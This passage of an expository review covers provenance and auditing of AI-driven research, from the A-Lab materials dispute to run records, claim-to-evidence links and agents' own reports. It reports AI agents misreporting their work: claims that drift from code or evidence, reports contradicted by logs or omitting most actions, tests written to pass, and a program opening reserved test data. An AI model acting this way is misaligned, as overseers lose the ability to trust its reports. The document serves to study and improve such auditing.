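| 40 | The 41, minus Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the team had included in the software's training data by mistake |
| 36, in the correction | The 40, minus four that the authors now consider inconclusive |

The critics' 36 includes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and both of the compounds that people made, while the correction's 36 includes none of them. Leeman and colleagues put the success rate at 5% (three of 58) and contrast it with the A-Lab paper's 78%, but the 78% is 43 of 55, because the team had left out three targets with doubtful calculations. Out of 58, it would be 74%. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, gives the A-Lab's misidentification rate as 12%, apparently by counting all five compounds that dropped out of the original 41. Only four of those dropped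 out over identification, and their identity is still undecided.

### The authors' answer

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to the first criticisms in December 2023 by posting further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he readily agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. That fairly describes much of the paper, which is mainly about getting robots, recipes and analysis to work together, but it is less convincing as a defense of calling the materials novel in the title.

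In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues concede that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty. They say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also refitted the diffraction patterns by hand to check whether any known crystal other than the target could explain the peaks. This confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. For the other four, X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from known crystals with similar patterns. Independent reviewers assessed the re-analysis.

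The re-analysis has some advantages over the critique by Leeman and colleagues, who worked from data they had traced from published graphs and don't claim that their fits are definitive. For many compounds, they named a likely known alternative without doing a full refinement.

Still, the two sides disagree less about the powders than their counts of three and 36 suggest. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partially disordered form. The critics reject this definition because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. A powder that contains the disordered form of a target can therefore be both a success by the paper's definition and a known compound, as the critics say. The correction is decent evidence that the A-Lab can usually make roughly what it intends to, but it doesn't support the claim of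 discovery.

The corrected supplement weakens that claim further. In 2023 the team believed that 52 of the 58 targets had not been reported before. The supplement now lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 38 of the 42 successes (the 40, plus the two that people made). It lists no earlier work for 13 of the 57 remaining targets, and the team reported making only four of those. The A-Lab's headline success rate therefore came mostly from compounds that were already known or closely related to known ones. Such compounds are understandably easier to make, especially for software that picks recipes by analogy with known recipes.

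### What the records could and couldn't do

Outsiders could check the A-Lab's claims because the team had published the diffraction patterns of its reported successes and the structure files used to fit them. The critics could tell from the structure files that some fits used a different crystal from the predicted one. The team could refit the original patterns for its correction without making any powder again. But the patterns were in a poor format, and the critics' software couldn't pick out the green dots that marked the measured data, so they had to reconstruct each pattern by adding the fitted curve to the plotted error.

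da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, present the A-Lab as an example of the trouble with AI systems that work as "black boxes". The neural networks may well be hard to interpret, but the critics didn't need to interpret them. They compared the measurements with the conclusions, and could have done the same if a person had made the identifications. Logs might help reviewers find flaws in AI research in a similar way, provided that the logs hold the measurements themselves and not just the agent's verdict.

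The A-Lab also kept a good record of its own breakdowns. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations had errors, mostly mechanical ones such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. This kind of error log can't reveal a wrong identification, because a wrong identification doesn't cause a mechanical failure. The robot scientist Adam had a similar problem with the gene YIL033C. The record of the experiment was complete, but the likely mistake involved an explanation that the software couldn't consider.

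The A-Lab lacked a single stated definition of "novel", which more logging would not have supplied. The 2023 paper used the word for compounds that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), for compounds with no known published report, and for compounds absent from the software's training data. Leeman and colleagues credit the team for stating that it had used the ICSD, but a compound can be missing from that database and still have been known for decades. If the team had written down one definition before the first run, along with the evidence needed to meet it, a reader could have checked each of the 41 compounds against it.

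The other was an independent check of every identification before publication. *Nature*'s reviewers approved the paper before the manual refit of all the claimed successes. An independent crystallographer could have tried to explain each pattern with known compounds. The team could also have measured which elements each crystal contained, as several chemical societies require for new materials. This is difficult when a powder is a mixture, because the measurement averages everything in it.

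Chemists had received a smaller warning in 2019, when researchers working with an organic synthesis robot had to correct a paper because they had misidentified a compound.

Checks like these take time, and the A-Lab was meant to be fast. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that if people have to analyze every sample, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. Dairaghi reports that, as a compromise, the A-Lab group's newer diffraction software flags ambiguous results for an expert to review. This should save a lot of work, but only if the software correctly identifies the ambiguous results. In 2023, the A-Lab's software passed patterns that fitted a known compound just as well.

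## What must be recorded to reconstruct a machine learning run?

To reconstruct a training or evaluation run, a reader needs to know what the run loaded, what it ran on and what it produced. Chemists could recheck the A-Lab's claims because the team had published its X-ray patterns. A machine learning run leaves less evidence behind. Its settings are lost from memory when the program ends, the next run may overwrite its files, and the software it depends on may be updated the following week. A program therefore has to save the evidence during the run.

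The table lists the minimum to record. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the code.

| Part of the record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Code version, with any uncommitted edits | The saved code runs, but it isn't the code that produced the score. |
| Settings as the program loaded them | The reader sees the value someone intended, which another file or program may have replaced. |
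| Data fingerprint, and which items went to training and which to testing | The data may have changed under the same file name, and a reader can't check whether test items leaked into training. |
| Seed | A reader can't repeat the run closely, and may mistake a lucky start for an improvement. |
| Software and hardware versions | The code crashes on a newer library, or runs and gives different numbers. |
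| Scorer version | Two scores look comparable but come from different tests. |
| Raw outputs, such as the model's answers | If the scorer had a bug, someone has to run the model again to correct the score. |
| Failed, discarded and cancelled runs | The best of 100 attempts looks like the result of one. |

The record of a run must include software versions, because version problems ruin many attempts to repeat an analysis. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a study by Samuel and Mietchen (2024) of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, all of which listed libraries that the researchers could install. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 gave the original result. Missing or broken libraries were the largest cause of failure. K-Dense's own team compared its research assistant with two rival products but did not record the version number of its own build or of Claude Science, one of the rivals.

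Recording a run's random seed does not guarantee that the run can be reproduced exactly. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a page from a Harvard handbook, advises researchers to set and log a seed for every source of randomness in the program. It also warns that some operations on graphics processors (GPUs) vary even with a fixed seed, and that results can differ between GPU models, library versions and numbers of processes.

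Continuing an interrupted run takes more information than repeating one from the start. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) lists the optimizer's internal state (the running totals that guide each adjustment), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the order of the training data. When a model also chooses the next experiment, the record must include its queue of candidate experiments and its stopping rule. If these pieces are saved at different moments, the restored program can run without errors but no longer continue the original experiment.

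Failed runs are worth recording because the kept runs alone don't show how often changes helped. In *Building Infrastructure for Autonomous Research*, Takagi ran a loop like Karpathy's on a laptop, with a language model proposing changes to an image classifier. Of 21 runs, the program kept three and discarded 16, and two crashed. One of the three kept runs was the unchanged baseline, so only two of the 20 changes helped.

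Takagi also objects that the usual results table gives every run a row but has no column linking it to the run it built on. If an early success was a fluke, every run that built on it inherits the problem, and the table doesn't show which runs those are. Each entry should include the identifier of its parent run. The entry for a cancelled run should also include the time and reason for the cancellation, because an agent that stops unpromising runs early has already selected which runs finish.

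### A setting that changed after the save

The technology publisher O'Reilly carried a first-person account of autoresearch going wrong. The writer left an agent running overnight on a rented GPU. By morning it had finished 40 runs, kept nine, discarded 28 and crashed three times. Validation loss had fallen by 5.9%. But runs 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, so the writer started reading the logs.

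The rented machine was also running a linter, a program that checks code for errors and tidies its style. Each time the agent saved `train.py`, the linter changed a learning-rate setting called `SCALAR_LR` from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent would set it to 0.5, commit the file and start the run, which then used 0.3. Nothing crashed, and the scores were plausible. The agent checked its work with Git diffs, which compare versions of a file, but didn't check which value the program had loaded.

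Git could probably have exposed the change at the right moment. If the linter edited the file after the commit, a comparison just before launch would have shown one altered line. If it edited the file before the commit, the commit itself would contain 0.3. The writer's proposed remedy is a file integrity check before every run, which takes about three lines of code. If *h* is the fingerprint function, the harness starts the run only when

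*h*(`train.py` at launch) = *h*(`train.py` as the agent saved it)

That would have stopped the first affected run, but it wouldn't catch a command-line option that overrides the file. The training program should therefore also log its settings after loading them, and it must read them from the variables that the training code uses. A second copy of "0.5" typed into the logging code would put the wrong value in the log every time.

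It is less clear how much computing time the linter wasted. The writer estimates about four hours, but 40 five-minute runs take three hours and 20 minutes, so the estimate must include the time between runs. The writer doesn't report repeating any runs at 0.5, and the agent may have used up the easy improvements by run 30. The runs that used 0.3 could also still be compared with one another. It is clearer that the linter damaged the record, because anyone who looked up the agent's chosen setting would attach those scores to a learning rate that the runs never used.

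### A clean split with shared performances

In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes using a program built on language models to do research for an app that names songs at live shows by the band Goose. The program had to work out whether two recordings were performances of the same song. It made pairs of recordings and divided the pairs at random between training and testing. Meiklejohn had told it to keep the two sets separate, and its report showed a clean split.

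No pair was in both sets, but performances were. Performance A could appear with B in training and with C in the test, so the program could score well by recognizing A instead of learning what makes two performances the same song. If *P*(*X*) is the set of performances that appear in a set of pairs *X*, the split met the first of these conditions and failed the second:

training pairs ∩ test pairs = ∅

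*P*(training pairs) ∩ *P*(test pairs) = ∅

Random splitting makes this kind of leak almost certain. Suppose each performance appears in ten pairs and a fifth of all pairs go to the test set. A performance in a test pair is absent from training only if its other nine pairs are also in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The safe method is to divide the performances first and then make pairs only within each group. After the correction, the classifier that used only audio measurements scored lower, although it still picked up some useful signal.

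The record needed to list the performances that each side had loaded, so that a few lines of code could count the overlap. A data fingerprint would not have revealed the overlap, because the program had loaded the right data. Choosing the right unit to list is as important as keeping the list. The unit might be the patient for medical images, or the original document for web text.

Meiklejohn then started a second round under a stricter written method, which reserved five songs (25 recordings) for a final test. Before the program had settled on a method, its development code had already opened all but three of them. The five songs carried a "reserved" label in one of the data files, but no code enforced it. Meiklejohn concludes that a safeguard has to be code that can halt a run. That seems right, and such code should also log each time a program opens the reserved data, so that a reader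 can tell whether the data was still unseen at the final test.

In both cases somebody had recorded the intended state, but the run did not match it. A run record must hold the observed state, meaning the value in memory, the items the program loaded, and the process that started. Self-driving laboratories likewise need to record a heater's setting separately from its measured temperature. The intended state is worth keeping as a separate entry, because a person or program can find the fault by comparing 0.5 with 0.3.

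### One run as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C's) PROV standard, which includes the PROV-O vocabulary, can describe a run like this. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of thing:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a score.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A training run is an activity.
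- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. It may be a person, an organisation or running software, so a linter counts as an agent here just as a research agent does.

The relations that connect them have past-tense names because they describe what happened. A "plan" is an entity that represents the steps someone intended.

The words "fixed aspects" are important. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities, because its location has changed. In the same way, `train.py` with 0.5 and `train.py` with 0.3 are two entities, although they share a name. One run from the linter case looks like this:

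| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| score | wasGeneratedBy | training run |
| training run | used | `train.py` with 0.3 |
| training run | used | `prepare.py` (the scorer) and the text data |
| training run | wasAssociatedWith | research agent, with `program.md` as the plan |
| `train.py` with 0.3 | wasDerivedFrom | `train.py` with 0.5 |
| `train.py` with 0.3 | wasGeneratedBy | reformatting |
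| reformatting | wasAssociatedWith | linter |
| `train.py` with 0.5 | wasGeneratedBy | edit |
| edit | wasAssociatedWith | research agent |
| research agent | actedOnBehalfOf | researcher |

A reader can trace the score back through the run, the file and the reformatting to the linter. But PROV is only a format, so a valid graph can still be wrong. If a program had built the graph from the agent's commits, the graph would wrongly link the score to the file with 0.5.

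*yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents a library that produces such graphs for models trained with PyTorch, a common toolkit, so researchers don't have to write them by hand. The researcher marks where the run starts and ends and chooses what to log, and the library automatically adds environment variables and the list of required libraries.

In PROV, a run that loads a file has "used" it even if the run then ignores it, and W3C doesn't specify how to decide whether an output derives from an input. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, notes that PROV also has no direct way to state that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The graph above can therefore link the score to the run, but it can't express whether the score justifies a sentence in the agent's report.

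### What the usual tools capture

Most teams already have tools that record part of this.

| Tool | Captures well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Committed code and its history | Uncommitted edits, data, libraries, settings given at launch |
| Experiment tracker | Scores over time, and settings that the script passes to it | Anything the researcher didn't log or switch on |
| Agent call tracing | Which model the agent called, when, and with what errors | What the computer did as a result |
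| Packaged workflow record | Inputs, programs and outputs, and how they connect | Details that the software running the workflow never collected |

An experiment tracker is a service that receives settings and scores from a training program. Weights & Biases' *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* explains that the company's tracker automatically records the latest commit when a run starts inside a Git folder. The tracker hides the commit and the launch command from outsiders, even in public projects. According to the Kempner Institute handbook, the tracker doesn't save a copy of the code unless an administrator allows it, and the researcher has to log the seed, the data version and the list of libraries.

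MLflow, another tracker, can record the branch, the commit and a diff of any uncommitted edits. The feature is experimental, meant for applications built on language models, and off by default. If the linter had altered the file after the commit but before MLflow read the folder, the diff would have contained the 0.3.

Call tracing covers the agent, not the training program. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a draft standard for what to record each time software calls a language model. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so the intended and observed states can be compared. Its seed field applies to the language model's choice of words, not to the training run. Prompts, answers and tool definitions are optional. Prompts and answers may contain personal data, and tool definitions can be large. A team that accepts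 the defaults will know that a call took place and the length of the answer, but not what the agent asked.

Even a full trace can't establish what the computer did, because an agent's request for a command doesn't prove that the command ran (Wong and Chen, 2026, *ExecWeave*). Operating system records can show that a process changed a file, but not which agent requested the change. Wong and Chen's software joins the two records. It links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits, and it labels the link as inferred. In tests, it correctly made no link when several processes fitted, but it could match a command to the wrong process when the true one was missing from the record.

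This observation also took a lot of time. In Wong and Chen's three test workloads, tasks took a median of 62.3% to 408.8% longer with the basic version of the observer. In autoresearch, where every run gets five minutes, a slowdown like that would raise the bill and also worsen the model's score, because the model would get through less text.

*K-Dense BYOK* describes a lighter method. The software compares the project folder before and after each command and fingerprints the files that changed. It labels each link between a step and a file "observed", "inferred" or "declared", where "declared" means that only the agent's own statement supports it. It never upgrades a declared link. The software detects changed files by their size and modification time. Changing 0.5 to 0.3 leaves the size the same, so in the linter case detection would depend on the time stamp alone. The log also lacks library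 versions and seeds, which *K-Dense BYOK* calls a gap at the center of the system.

Packaged records combine these pieces so that other people can use them. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) describes Workflow Run RO-Crate, which extends the RO-Crate packaging standard to cover computations. It can describe both the planned workflow and what ran, at three levels of detail. The simplest level, Process Run Crate, best fits an agent that decides each step as it goes, because such an agent has no workflow to describe in advance. Process Run Crate connects two programs when one read a file that the other wrote.

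Leo and colleagues checked their format against 20 kinds of information that matter in realistic uses and found that it covered nine fully and four in part. One of their examples records the training of a model that detects prostate cancer in microscope images. The package links the preparation, training and testing scripts to their logs and saved models, but how the images were split is recorded in a separate set of provenance files. Someone who wanted to rule out a leak like Meiklejohn's would have to open those files as well.

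They also reran a different image-analysis workflow from its package. The software had renamed the stored files after their fingerprints to avoid clashes, but the image format needed a file and a folder with matching names. The rerun therefore depended on the original names, which the package had also kept, though few people would expect a file name to affect a result.

### What to keep and what to delete

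Most of the minimum record is text, which takes up little space. If the code, settings and logs of a small run come to one megabyte, a night of 100 runs takes 100 megabytes. Saved models are much larger. A model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes two gigabytes. Continuing its training with a common type of optimizer requires saving two more numbers per parameter, which add eight gigabytes at four bytes each.

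Saved models from discarded runs are the obvious things to delete first. The rest of the record should let someone train a similar model again, though perhaps not an identical one. The row, code, settings and error message of a failed run should stay. So should the model's raw test answers, which are usually small and let people apply a corrected scorer without rerunning the model.

For large datasets, the Kempner Institute recommends storing the location and a fingerprint instead of a copy, and Leo and colleagues also allow links to remote files. This saves a lot of space, but a fingerprint can only show that the data has changed. It can't restore the original, so somebody still has to keep one copy where agents can't alter it.

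A record can often summarise repeated events. Wong and Chen's graph can store 17 openings of the same file as one link with the count and the first and last times. This is enough detail for a library file but not for a held-out test set, where a reader needs to know which openings came before the agent chose its final program.

When a recorder leaves something out to save space, it should mark the gap. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether an event didn't happen or the recorder dropped it. *K-Dense BYOK* doesn't fingerprint files over 512 megabytes and shortens tool inputs over four kilobytes, but it marks each affected step.

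Deleting all the files from abandoned work also depends on provenance. Meiklejohn abandoned both rounds of work and had their files removed from the project folder. An inventory later in May found 1,120 files generated by that work in shared storage outside the folder, and a newer analysis had loaded 131 of them to calculate a cutoff. Removing those 131 barely changed the cutoff, but the program had no complete record of where its files had come from. With a "wasDerivedFrom" link for each file, a cleanup program could have started from the abandoned recordings and measurements and found everything made from them. The deletion needs its own entry, with each file's fingerprint, the time, and who ordered it.

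## How can a claim in a report be traced to its evidence?

A reader can trace a claim if someone has kept a claim record for it, which is an entry containing one statement from a report, the evidence it rests on, and the outcome of checking it. Run records let a reader trace a score back to the code and data, but a reader of a paper starts with a sentence, such as "our method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points", and must first find out which scores it refers to.

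### What a list of calls leaves out

Call tracing can list everything an agent asked a model or a tool to do. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, an August 2026 proposal by Xiangyu Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, includes a made-up call trace of a workflow that runs for six hours and 12 minutes. The figure shows how long each phase took, such as 28 minutes for writing, and a handful of individual calls. It leaves out 814 more events for lack of space.

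The trace is complete, but it doesn't help much with checking the 4.2 points. A reviewer would have to find the model call that wrote the sentence, guess which experiment the sentence refers to, and search the tool outputs for the results of an experiment that may have finished hours earlier. Even if those results were in the model's prompt when it wrote the sentence, the model may have copied them incorrectly.

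Experiment trackers and Git don't link sentences to scores either. A team can add the link itself, in a tag or a file name, but another team will do it differently, and a reviewer then has to learn each team's habits. Yin and colleagues want a common format that keeps four relations separate:

| Relation | What a reader can look up | What goes wrong if it is mixed up with the others |
|---|---|---|
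| Derivation | What this draft, program or claim came from | A sentence comes from an earlier draft, so it looks well founded, but the data doesn't support it. |
| Evidence | Which measurement or source supports a claim | A paper cites a real table whose numbers contradict the sentence. |
| Scoring | Who or what judged it, and by what rule | A program descends from a strong one, but its own score comes from an unreliable scorer. |
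| Steering | Which human instruction changed the course of the work | A new plan follows from a person's instruction but drops a limit that the person set. |

In this format, anything a reviewer might want to inspect, such as a draft, code version, experiment log or claim, is a separate object with its own identifier. The files can stay where they are, because the record needs only their addresses and fingerprints. Programs record every change as a new event at the end of a log and may not edit earlier events. Software works out the current state, such as the list of accepted claims, by reading the events in order. If an agent drops a claim, a new event is added to the log and the claim no longer appears in the list.

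### A gain of 4.2 points, step by step

The main example in the proposal is a draft that claims a gain of 4.2 points when the experiment shows less. It doesn't give the true gain, so suppose that the old method scored 83.2% and the new one 84.7%, while the draft has 87.4% for the new one. (The last two figures come from a shorter example in the same paper.) The real gain is 1.5 points. The record grows like this:

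1. The experiment log gets an entry, `i_exp`, with a fingerprint and the address of its table of results.
2. The writing agent produces a draft, which gets the entry `i_draft`.
3. An extraction program takes the sentence about accuracy out of the draft. The log records this as an event that leads from `i_draft` to a new object, `i_claim`, and includes the extractor's version.
4. The entry for `i_claim` holds the text of the claim and names `i_exp` as its evidence. It also has a binding, which points to the particular row and value in the table.
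5. A checking program reads the claim and the bound value.
6. The checker's verdict becomes an entry of its own: "unsupported", because of a mismatch, with the claimed and extracted values side by side.

When the writing agent corrects the sentence, the log adds an event linking the old claim to a new one containing 1.5. The new claim needs its own check. The old claim and its failed check stay in the log, much as good laboratory practice keeps a wrong measurement readable next to its replacement. Keeping them helps a reviewer find other places where the wrong number was used. For example, if the agent had already copied the 4.2 into the abstract, a reviewer could find the copy by searching for everything derived from the old claim.

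A reviewer could also run these queries:

- List the claims in the final paper that have no evidence, failed a check, or rest on evidence that has since gone out of date.
- Take one number in the paper and return the table entry behind it, the value there and the checker's verdict.
- Show the ancestors of the winning program, along with the candidates that the search rejected.
- Find the result, review comment or human instruction that caused a change of plan.
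- List the content that the team has hidden from reviewers, with the reason.

These queries work only if the log follows some rules. Every final claim must have a binding, a failed check or an "unsupported" label, so that a program can find any claim that has none of these. A team may hide the private content of a logged event, but not that the event happened. Each verdict must include the version of the checker that produced it. If a later version produces a different verdict, both stay in the log.

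The format would also work for physical experiments. A claim that a material is new would link to the sample, the X-ray file, the set of known compounds and the rule for calling something new. With these links, critics in the A-Lab dispute could have seen at once which rule the laboratory had applied to each compound.

This is still a proposal, and Yin and colleagues haven't tested whether it helps reviewers find mistakes faster. They say it's useful only if it reduces the work of reviewing, and suggest timing reviewers with and without it. Parts of the idea are already in use. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a research workbench that puts links between claims and evidence into packages that other researchers can import.

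### Supported, drifted or unverifiable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, did test a system that keeps such links. Their system, XCIENTIST, comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It stores passages from the literature, tracks each component of a design as it changes, and sets out in advance which comparisons a claim will need. They use "claim drift" for a mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the basis it gives for the claim. The mismatch can arise in three places:

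- **Between the source and the idea.** A paper found an effect under narrow conditions, and the agent cites it as if the effect were general.
- **Between the idea and the code.** The agent describes one method and tests another.
- **Between the experiment and the claim.** The whole system improved, and the agent credits one component that it never tested separately.

XCIENTIST itself came close to the second problem, claim drift. Its task was to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to the model's predictions. Its first design replaced the model instead and performed worse. If the report had presented that score as the effect of an added correction, the claim would have drifted. A design can change without causing drift if its description is updated to match.

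An audit then sorts claims into supported, drifted and unverifiable, where "unverifiable" means that the auditor couldn't find enough evidence to decide. The claim drift rate is

CDR = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims that need the relation

In a study of neural networks that solve heat equations, for example, 38 of XCIENTIST's claims depended on whether the code matched the described method. One had drifted and two were unverifiable, a rate of 3/38, or 7.9%. Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other systems on three relations in each of three tasks. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons, at 3.6–16.7%. The other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

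"Drift rate" is an unfortunate name for this number, because most of what it counts is missing evidence. Adding up the published counts makes this clearer. (A claim can appear more than once if it depends on more than one relation.)

| System | Claims checked | Drifted | Unverifiable | Unverifiable claims that a wider search found had drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
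| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

In the first audit, EvoScientist and XCIENTIST had almost the same share of confirmed drift, a little under 1%. But half of the other systems' claims were unverifiable, compared with 7% of XCIENTIST's.

The last column comes from a second pass, in which a language model with web access looked for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable claims. Of the 172 claims from the three comparison systems, 113 were supported, 34 had drifted, and 25 remained undecided. The 34 that had drifted are more than twice the number of mismatches the first audit had confirmed. A reader can't tell which unverifiable claims are supported without searching for the missing evidence.

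There are reasons to discount XCIENTIST's lead. Its own developers designed the audit, and each system was judged on its own claims, which differed in number and kind. A language model extracted and judged the claims, though ordinary code checked its quotations, recalculated numbers, and did not count a report's repetition of its own claim as support. When people reviewed 20 of the verdicts, they changed six, five of them because they found run records that the automated audit had missed. The result is decent evidence that keeping the links makes claims easier to check, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate.

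### Claims that rest on other people's papers

Many claims in a report rest on the literature instead of an experiment. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, are concerned with "deep research" agents, which search for sources and write long reports about them. They propose four measures:

- provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
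- provenance soundness = citations whose source really supports the claim / all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all such conflicts
- audit effort = the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim

In one example, two agents use the same four papers to answer whether language models are more accurate when they can look things up. One agent writes that looking things up is better for all factual tasks and for models of every size. Only one of its three claims has a traceable source, only one of its four citations supports the claim it is cited for, and it mentions neither of two conflicts in the evidence. The other agent gets full marks. It limits the gain to models with under a billion parameters and reports that large models did about as well or better from memory.

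Coverage and soundness need separate scores because a claim can cite a real paper that found the opposite. Contradiction transparency will be harder to use, since calculating the share of conflicts a report disclosed requires knowing all of them. Even in the illustration, the conflict count is two for the first agent and one for the second, though both read the same papers.

Rasheed and colleagues also say that a report is auditable only if someone can check it with far less effort than it took to produce, using just the report, the links and the cited sources. A report fails if the checker has to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs. This standard is sensible for a literature review, but it can only be a first stage in checking a claim that a training method works, because even a perfect link from the claim to the score can't show whether a rerun would produce the same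 score.

### What public systems release

Most public systems don't release enough to attempt any of this. Besides code, seeds and traces, the survey of 24 systems by Ding and colleagues covered prompts, the selection of results and checks for novelty:

| Disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| How the makers selected results | 16 of 24 | 67% |
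| Seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Any method of checking that an idea was new | 9 of 24 | 38% |

The gap between code and trace releases remains when older systems, or the few that work on chemistry and materials, are excluded. Among the 22 systems from 2023 onwards, 41% released seeds or traces, and among the 19 that work only on AI and machine learning, 42% did. But there are so few systems that a single one moves the overall figure by four points.

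One person did the survey's main coding from full papers. A second person independently coded ten of the systems from abstracts alone, and agreed on 90% of the labels for released artifacts, but only 60% for novelty checks, 60% for the selection of results and 50% for how autonomous the system was. The figures for code and traces are therefore firmer than the other two, but abstracts rarely mention seeds or traces, so even the 90% is hard to interpret.

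Nobody tested whether the released code runs. A system also counts toward the 38% if it released seeds but no traces, and a reader can't use a seed to find which sentence a run supports. The survey has no category for links between claims and evidence, so the share of systems that publish something like a claim record is unknown, though it is probably lower than 38%.

### When the record is wrong

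A claim record is only as good as the step that turns a sentence into something a program can check. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) tried this step on 243 claims from 33 research packages, most of them compiled by software from existing papers. Where it could, an AI agent wrote a test for each claim, specifying which numbers to compare and over which cases. A second AI reviewed the tests, and ordinary code ran them.

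One paper stated that its method trained a model 8.4 times as fast as a rival. The training times in its own table were 5,128.3 and 592.1, and

5,128.3 / 592.1 ≈ 8.66

Rounding can't explain this, since a figure that rounds to 8.4 must lie between 8.35 and 8.45. People presumably missed the error because the 8.4 isn't in the table, so nothing looks wrong until someone does the division. The paper's authors confirmed the error, and a second paper's authors confirmed a similar one in theirs.

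But four of the eight claims the software flagged were flagged because of errors in the record, not in the paper. In one case, the program that compiled the record had swapped the headings of two columns. In two others, it had turned a cautious claim into a strict one. An extraction error can also link a false claim to a row that happens to match, which is harder to notice because nobody investigates claims that pass. A reviewer needs to see the original sentence and table next to the extracted version.

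He and colleagues had a faithful test and usable evidence for only 54 of the 243 claims. Of those 54, 14 remained undecided, half of them because the papers had rounded their numbers too much. Of the claims without a test, 123 needed another kind of check, such as a mathematical proof. A claim record is still useful for these, but its verdict will often have to be "needs human review".

### Who does the extra work

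Running a check takes little time. In He and colleagues' experiments, the fixed program took 1.66 seconds per check and caught all 553 errors that they had planted in tables from two papers. Two language-model judges took about 15 and 17 seconds and caught 342 and 319, though the program had the advantage of correctly written tests. Creating the links takes more work, and a research agent can produce thousands of files in a night. Yin and colleagues suggest giving most objects only an identifier and a fingerprint, and reserving detailed bindings for selected claims. Numerical comparisons and claims of novelty seem like good places to start.

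The research agent could itself link each claim to its evidence as it makes the claim, when it has the relevant table at hand. He et al. favor this approach but acknowledge that whoever writes a test can leave out the hard cases. An agent trying to get its claim to pass has a reason to leave them out.

Separate software can also build the links. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that watches an ordinary agent session and draws a graph linking the final claims to the files, commands and tests behind them. In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a Python library and reported one passing test run. The graph showed two runs, the first covering the function's normal behavior and the second covering a case the agent had thought of later.

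A language model can link claims to steps with no effort from the research agent, but it has to guess which step supports which claim. Kim and colleagues warn that these guesses can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the raw records one click away. They haven't measured how often the links are right. Until someone does, a record should label these links as inferred.

### A well-linked claim that is still wrong

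The most serious objection is that a claim can be false even when its number passes every check. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 188 projects produced by an automated research system, each meant to include a report and code. They couldn't audit 92 of them, mostly because data or saved models were missing. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in 33 of the other 96, but in eight of those 33, the code or the experiment didn't match the report.

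One project in the collection reported cutting its error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 and credited the improvement to a particular way of adding information about who was likely to receive a treatment. The code used a different technique. A record that linked 0.1539 to the correct row would mark the number as supported, but a reader would credit the improvement to a method that nobody had tested. The claim also needs a link from the description of the method to the lines of code that implement it.

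Checking that second link is harder than comparing numbers. Shen and colleagues built an automated auditor that both reads and runs the code. It caught seven of the eight mismatched projects, but its overall verdict agreed with the human auditors' for only 71% of the 96 projects. The auditor is accurate enough to decide where a person should look first, but not to replace the person.

Some errors would pass even these checks. A comparison against a badly tuned rival method can have correct numbers, matching code and a complete set of links. So can a score chosen as the best of 100 random seeds, unless the claim must also link to the 99 runs that the agent discarded.

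## Can an agent's own account of its work serve as the record?

An agent's report is a useful guide to its work, but it can't serve as the record. Researchers who compared reports with logs found that reports leave out most of what agents do, which is usually harmless, but that more than a third contain a claim that the log contradicts or doesn't support. A claim record therefore needs to link to evidence that the agent didn't write, because another sentence by the same agent adds no support.

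### What a short report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Nearly every session has a log of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. Most sessions also end with a message in which the agent describes what it did. A language model split each final message into claims. Text-matching rules, with a language model for the harder cases, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. The omission rate is

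omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)

In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, omission averaged 90.6%.

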